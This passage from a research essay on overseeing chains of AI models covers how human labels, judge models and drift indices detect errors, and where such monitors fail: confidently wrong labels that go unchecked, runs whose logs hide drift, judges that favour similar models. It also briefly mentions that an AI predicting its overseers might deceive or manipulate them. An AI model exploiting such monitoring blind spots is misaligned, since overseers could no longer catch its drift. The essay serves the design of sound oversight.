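The second stage used no further human labels. The team kept a pair if the best reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models decided, again with gold examples. The team also trained a second reward model on human-verified pairs alone and used it as another filter. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

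Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of that set. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests the total was closer to 100,000, or 0.4%.

These few labels had a large effect. In tests on one round of the first stage, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar gold pairs raised their gain by 0.9 points. The quality of the human work also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while those with written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2.

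The team also had different combinations of annotators relabel the gold pairs and measured how often they agreed with the original labels:

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

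People had used AI tools to make the original labels, which probably favours methods that include them. The annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This is sensible for building a clean dataset, but it puts little human effort into disputed questions of value, where a developer may most need to know what people want.

### Why 2% or 6% may not be enough for a chain

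Both studies deal with preferences between written answers, and both hold the standard fixed while a reward model learns it. The researchers could also locate their labellers' mistakes, because enough of the other labels were right or because gold labels exposed the errors. Neither study ran for several generations of models, each producing new kinds of answers. In such a chain, the reward models would become outdated, and the developer would need new gold labels to find their new faults.

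A more basic weakness of selecting cases by uncertainty is that it can miss errors the reward model is confident about. Suppose a model labels 10,000 pairs of answers and gets 1,000 wrong, 600 with no pattern and 400 because it consistently prefers longer answers. A reward model trained on these labels learns the same preference, so it assigns high confidence to those 400 wrong labels. People who judge the 1,000 pairs it is least certain about might correct most of the 600 but see none of the 400. The preference for length then gets no human correction and can grow at every link in the chain.

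If people also judged a random 500 of the remaining 9,000 pairs, they would find about 22 of those mistakes. Correcting 22 labels changes little, but the developer can see from 22 mistakes in the same direction that the fault exists, and can then search for more or change the instructions.

RLTHF includes a small check of this kind. Before the first round, people look at under 0.1% of the data, taken from the confident end of the ranking, to make sure the labelling model has broadly understood the task. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs. If one confident label in 200 had a certain fault, a sample of 160 would contain no example of it 45% of the time.

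The Skywork method is less likely to miss confident mistakes, because on a gold pair they trigger as much retrieval as hesitant ones. It can still find only the kinds of mistake that the gold pairs reveal. In the second stage, a pair also goes unexamined when its existing label is wrong and the reward model agrees with it.

Random checks can miss rare mistakes. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 cases needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. To catch rare mistakes that could do great harm, a developer would also have to select cases by how much harm a mistake could do. A reasonable plan would use most judgments on cases likely to contain mistakes and reserve some for random cases and some for cases where a mistake would be dangerous, but none of these studies measured the best split. The developer should record the random cases separately, because including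 cases chosen for their likely mistakes would exaggerate the overall error rate.

### Combining human and AI raters

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed assigning each case to whoever is likely to judge it correctly. AI raters judge the cases they are confident about. People judge the rest and can use an AI assistant.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI rater judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the most common one. The researchers gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

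| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Without help, people judged 71.3% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict improved their accuracy most. In a later round with more practised raters, this no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

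This selection also missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. Of about 236 mistakes, only about 111 were among the 280 sentences. The rest were in the confident group, which nobody checked under this scheme.

The benefit nearly disappeared in broader tests. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for their study to detect reliably. On deception-detection tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

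*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The panel was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so choosing perfectly between the two would have reached 78.0%.

 The methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two did slightly worse, on average, than simply using the better one.

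Their results also matter for selecting cases by disagreement. Sonnet's mistakes correlated more strongly with those of Google's Gemini (0.60) than human mistakes did with those of either model (0.41), so a committee of models would agree on some wrong answers that people could have corrected. In tests of deceptive behaviour, where Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had found confidence uninformative, people were relatively often right when the model was wrong.

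This advantage was smaller when people saw AI suggestions. Without help, the panels were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, the figure was 20.6%. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but the drop fits the evidence that people adopt a model's mistakes.

### Must people keep supplying judgments about values?

Bridgers and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better at everything else. They argue that human values change and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them. They describe questions of human values as cases on which people are, by definition, more accurate than AI.

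In a forum comment on the proposal, Charlie Steiner objected that people's answers depend on the context and the wording of the question. People sometimes reject their own earlier answers on reflection, so their answers can't always be right. Steiner also expected AI to become good enough to predict how people would respond in new situations.

Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word. They argued that people are the source of information about human values, so an action can't accord with those values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. They suggested getting better information through deliberation, expert judgment and AI help with spotting inconsistencies.

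Steiner agreed about the source but not about the need to keep consulting it. Steiner argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't have to meet. Steiner added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

In their last reply in the *Human-AI Complementarity* discussion, Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know without human input that the predictions were accurate. They accepted that people could do less once tests had shown an AI to be accurate, but said people would still have to take part in some way, because values change and the system might drift. An AI that predicts people well might also learn to deceive them.

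Both sides allow the amount of human judgment to fall as predictions improve. The reply about checking is the stronger argument for an oversight chain. Suppose a model has correctly predicted 990 of a committee's last 1,000 verdicts. That record is good evidence that it will predict verdicts on similar proposals, but weak evidence that it will do so for a kind of proposal the committee has never considered. The developer can find out whether it does only by having people judge some of the new proposals, preferably before they see the model's predictions.

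## Measuring drift with a limited number of human labels

People have to judge a random sample of a model's work to measure how far it has drifted. Using a judge model as well can rarely reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### What a chain's own records can't show

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far models checking each other can replace the human sample. Suppose two runs of a system leave exactly the same record, meaning every input, output and log that the system can read, but only one run has drifted. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record.

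In their example, a coding agent has to update a certain service and can reach it only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service and every reply looks normal, the log is identical to that of a successful run. Authenticated information about which service the alias reaches would distinguish the two cases.

The proof applies only where such a pair of runs can occur, and a developer has to establish that for each system. Such a pair is easy to imagine in an oversight chain. Suppose all the stored human labels are for short programs, and model C starts writing long ones. People might accept the long programs or object that nobody can check them. The stored labels and the models' verdicts are the same either way, so the developer has to ask people about the long programs to find out which.

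Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that runs some program and switches goals if the program ever stops. Predicting the switch for every such program would require solving the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Checks over a fixed number of steps are still possible, so the result is a reason to keep checking a system while it runs.

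Without new human labels, statistical monitoring can flag unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in refusals, but it can't determine whether people would welcome the change. With human labels for a random sample, a developer can estimate how often the model departs from intent, and how far off that estimate is likely to be. The estimate describes the model's average behaviour, so it can't show that any particular run stayed on intent.

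### How many labels a comparison needs

If a model agrees with people on a share p of cases, and people judge n cases chosen at random, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% agreement, 900 labels give a standard error of 1 percentage point. The measured agreement rate will then be within about two points of the true rate 95% of the time. Because this rate measures agreement with human labels, it reflects intent only as well as the labellers can judge it.

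Comparing two generations takes more labels, because both measurements contain error. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, each generation needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 is for a test with 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. Such a test has a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

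| Fall in agreement | Random labels for each generation |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | 15,000 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the training set.

Slow drift is very hard to detect between neighbouring models. If agreement falls by half a percentage point at each link, comparing a model with its predecessor takes about 58,000 labels per model. Comparing two models four links apart takes about 3,800 per model, so a developer should always compare the newest model with a much earlier one.

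The number of human labels needed also falls if two judge models give verdicts on the same pairs of answers, because each label then tests both. Suppose judge B is right and judge C is wrong on 4% of the pairs, and the reverse is true for 2%. About 1,200 labelled pairs are then enough to detect the two-point difference in accuracy. This doesn't work for answers that the models write themselves, since people have to judge each model's answers separately.

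### Adding a judge model's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small number of human labels with a large number from a judge model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

(judge's average on N cases) + (average of human score minus judge's score on n other cases)

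Suppose a judge approves 92% of 100,000 answers from model C. On another 1,000 answers, the judge approves 93% and people approve 88%. The judge's approval rate is five points too high, so the estimate for C is 92 − 5 = 87%.

The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

The first term is tiny because machine verdicts are inexpensive, so N can be very large. The second depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose that, among 1,000 answers labeled by people, the judge approved 70 that people rejected and rejected 20 that people approved. The standard error is then 0.94 points, compared with 1.03 for the human labels alone.

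A refined version takes a weighted average of this estimate and the one from human labels alone. With the best weights, the standard error in the example falls to 0.89 points. Human labels alone would reach that with about 1,330 answers, so the 100,000 machine verdicts add as much precision as about 330 more human labels.

### Why a judge can at best halve the work

Dorner and colleagues proved that such savings have a limit. No unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many machine verdicts it uses, if the judge is right at least half the time but wrong at least as often as the model it evaluates. The theorem covers yes-or-no scores on random samples.

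The proof first shows that the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's. It then covers every combination of errors that such a judge could make and shows that ρ² is never above one half.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones. The 800 answers it approves are all sound, so their variance is zero. Each of the 200 flagged answers is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so their variance is 0.25. The average variance is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge. Estimating the model's accuracy with a standard error of 1 percentage point then takes 500 human labels instead of 900. This reduction approaches its limit of one half as the model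 and the judge approach perfect accuracy.

A better judge can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. If it makes a tenth as many, the limit is a factor of 20. Large savings are therefore possible where judging is much easier than doing the work, as recursive reward modelling assumes.

An older model that judges its successor may be in the opposite position. Suppose the successor correctly answers every yes-or-no question that its predecessor does, plus some others. Using the predecessor's answers as the answer key then saves at most a ninth of the human labels. It also ranks such successors in reverse order, because every extra question a successor gets right is marked as a mistake.

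Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chat answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor was above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones because it depends on how many mistakes the judge and the evaluated model make.

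### How high agreement hides bias

Developers often justify using a judge model by citing how often it agrees with people. A judge with 95% agreement can still be wrong by five points about a model's average score, because its mistakes may all raise the score or all lower it.

Suppose 90% of B's answers are sound, but the judge approves only 85%, and its only mistakes are rejecting sound answers. For C, 85% are sound, but the judge approves 90%, and its only mistakes are approving faulty answers. The judge agrees with people 95% of the time in both cases, yet its approval rate rises five points from B to C while the share of sound answers falls five points.

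A judge that approves every answer provides no information, yet it has 95% agreement if 95% of the answers are sound. By contrast, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly.

### Correcting a judge's errors

A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing. If the judge approves a share p of all answers, approves sound answers at a rate a, and rejects faulty ones at a rate r, then the true share of sound answers is

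(p + r − 1)/(a + r − 1)

Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound answers, rejects 70% of faulty ones, and approves 72% of C's answers overall. The corrected share of sound answers is (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. The uncorrected approval rate would also understate any drift, since a ten-point fall in the share of sound answers would lower it by only six points.

People have to label some answers to measure the two rates, and the developer could have used those labels to measure the model directly. The correction is more precise than this direct measurement only if the judge is good enough. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, though even the small GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

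In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the two rates to test whether a model fails less often than some limit. The test becomes stricter when there are few human labels, which keeps the chance of passing an unsafe model close to a chosen level, such as 5%.

Their formulas also show how accurate the judge has to be. Suppose the limit on failures is 10%, the model's true failure rate is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of the failures. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound answers makes the test more likely to pass this model, but if the judge wrongly flags 5%, the developer would do better with the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the safe models, but with their own method the developer can see what kind of mistake the judge makes.

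*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It restricts the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels, which adds a little bias but reduces random error. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

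### When the correction goes out of date

All these methods can fail if the developer reuses human labels from an earlier model. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the new model's true accuracy differs from the old one's. Their correction allows for this difference, but it assumes the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for both models.

In a chain, a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose the share of sound answers falls from 70% in C to 65% in its successor, D, and the share of faulty answers the judge rejects falls from 70% to 50%. The judge approves 76% of D's answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's old rates gives an estimate that 77% are sound, so a five-point fall looks like a seven-point rise. Such a change is plausible because Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on newer models'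 answers.

Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary greatly between the models it evaluates, so a developer has to estimate it again for each one. Each tested generation needs its own human labels, even if the judge and its instructions stay the same.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

A judge is most likely to miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right or both are wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, the overlap is half of the maximum possible excess:

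(91 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.5

Their measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. Developers therefore can't avoid this bias just by stopping models from judging themselves.

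In a separate comparison of 130 models, the models' mistakes overlapped more as their accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues also found that student models in weak-to-strong training improved more when their mistakes differed from their supervisors', which may partly explain why the performance gap recovered (PGR) varies between tasks.

These results are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. The results don't prove that similarity causes the generous scores or that the trend continues in the newest models. But the risk is probably greater in an oversight chain, where successive models often share much of their training.

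### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a way to monitor drift that needs few human labels. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answers with its original ones:

0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each part is a measure of distance:

- **Meaning** compares numerical representations of the two answers.
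- **Distribution** compares the overall spread of recent answers with the original spread.
- **Structure** covers features such as length, lists and blocks of code.
- **Vocabulary** compares how often words occur.

Experts labelled which answers in a small calibration set had drifted substantially, and the researchers used these labels to choose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44.

The index measures change, not distance from intent. It rises when a model replaces a long wrong answer with a short correct one, but barely changes when the model drops the word "not" from a safety warning. If the original model was already off intent, a low score means only that it has stayed that way. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss this.

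In their results on questions that test truthfulness, the average index was 0.354, well below the threshold, but separate checks on the same tasks found 170 rule violations, more than half of them fabrications.

In the experiment, a single model, Qwen3 8B, revised its own answers for up to 20 rounds in response to prompts. Nobody trained a successor, so this wasn't an oversight chain either. The paper also reports inconsistent basic figures. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the size of the calibration set as both six and 18 tasks.

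An index like this could still be a useful alarm. A developer would ask people for more labels immediately after a sudden jump, but a low score doesn't justify skipping the regular human sample.

### A test over twenty links

A developer could measure the effect of the human share directly by running several chains that start from the same model and differ only in where their labels come from. Suppose each link uses 10,000 judgments, and the developer runs three chains of twenty links in each of four groups:

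| Group | Human labels at each link |
|---|---|
| No human labels | None |
| 1% fresh | 100 new ones on the current model's cases |
| 10% fresh | 1,000 new ones on the current model's cases |
| 10% stored | The same 1,000 from the first link, reused each time |

Comparing the last two groups would show how much it matters that labels are fresh.

The simple loop gives an idea of how long the chains have to be. With a per-link error of 1 point, no magnification and a starting error of zero, each group would need about this many test labels to tell it apart from the group with no human labels:

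| Human share | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,300 | 970 | 150 |
| 1% | 750,000 | 72,000 | 7,600 |

Ten links are enough to see the effect of a 10% share, but seeing the effect of a 1% share takes about twenty. People could judge 1,000 random answers from each chain after links 5 and 10, and 2,600 after link 20. Testing and training together would take about 120,000 human labels, slightly more than Skywork's annotators seem to have produced in nine months.

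The test labels are only useful if they stay independent of the training:

- **Keep them hidden.** Nobody should use them to train a model, choose a version or adjust a setting. The developer should also withhold the scores until the chains are finished, since Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden labels from repeated scores.
- **Use old and new prompts.** Half of the test prompts should stay the same throughout, to make generations comparable. The other half should come from the current model's work, to catch new kinds of behaviour.
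- **Hide the source.** People should judge each answer without knowing which group it came from or what any model thought of it.
- **Check the people too.** Each test should include several hundred answers from the first model. If people now judge those differently, their standards have changed.
- **Choose the main comparison in advance.** Comparing three groups with the fourth at three points makes nine tests. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 37%.

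The developer should also report each chain separately. If results differ widely among the three chains in a group, labelling more answers from each won't give a reliable estimate for the group, and the developer has to run more chains.

Prediction-powered inference could use a judge model to get more precise estimates from the same human test labels, with the judge's bias estimated again at each test. The main result should still rest on the human labels alone, because the judge may have the same faults as the chain.

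The group with no human labels would also give the first direct estimate of the gain. If the per-link error is 1 point, the simple loop predicts these errors:

| Gain | After 5 links | After 10 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 1.25 | 8.2 points | 33 points |

With 3,000 labels at each measurement, the standard error would be less than one percentage point, so the developer could tell these cases apart by the tenth link. The developer could then use the estimated gain and per-link error to predict how the groups with human labels would behave over the next ten links, and check that prediction at link 20.
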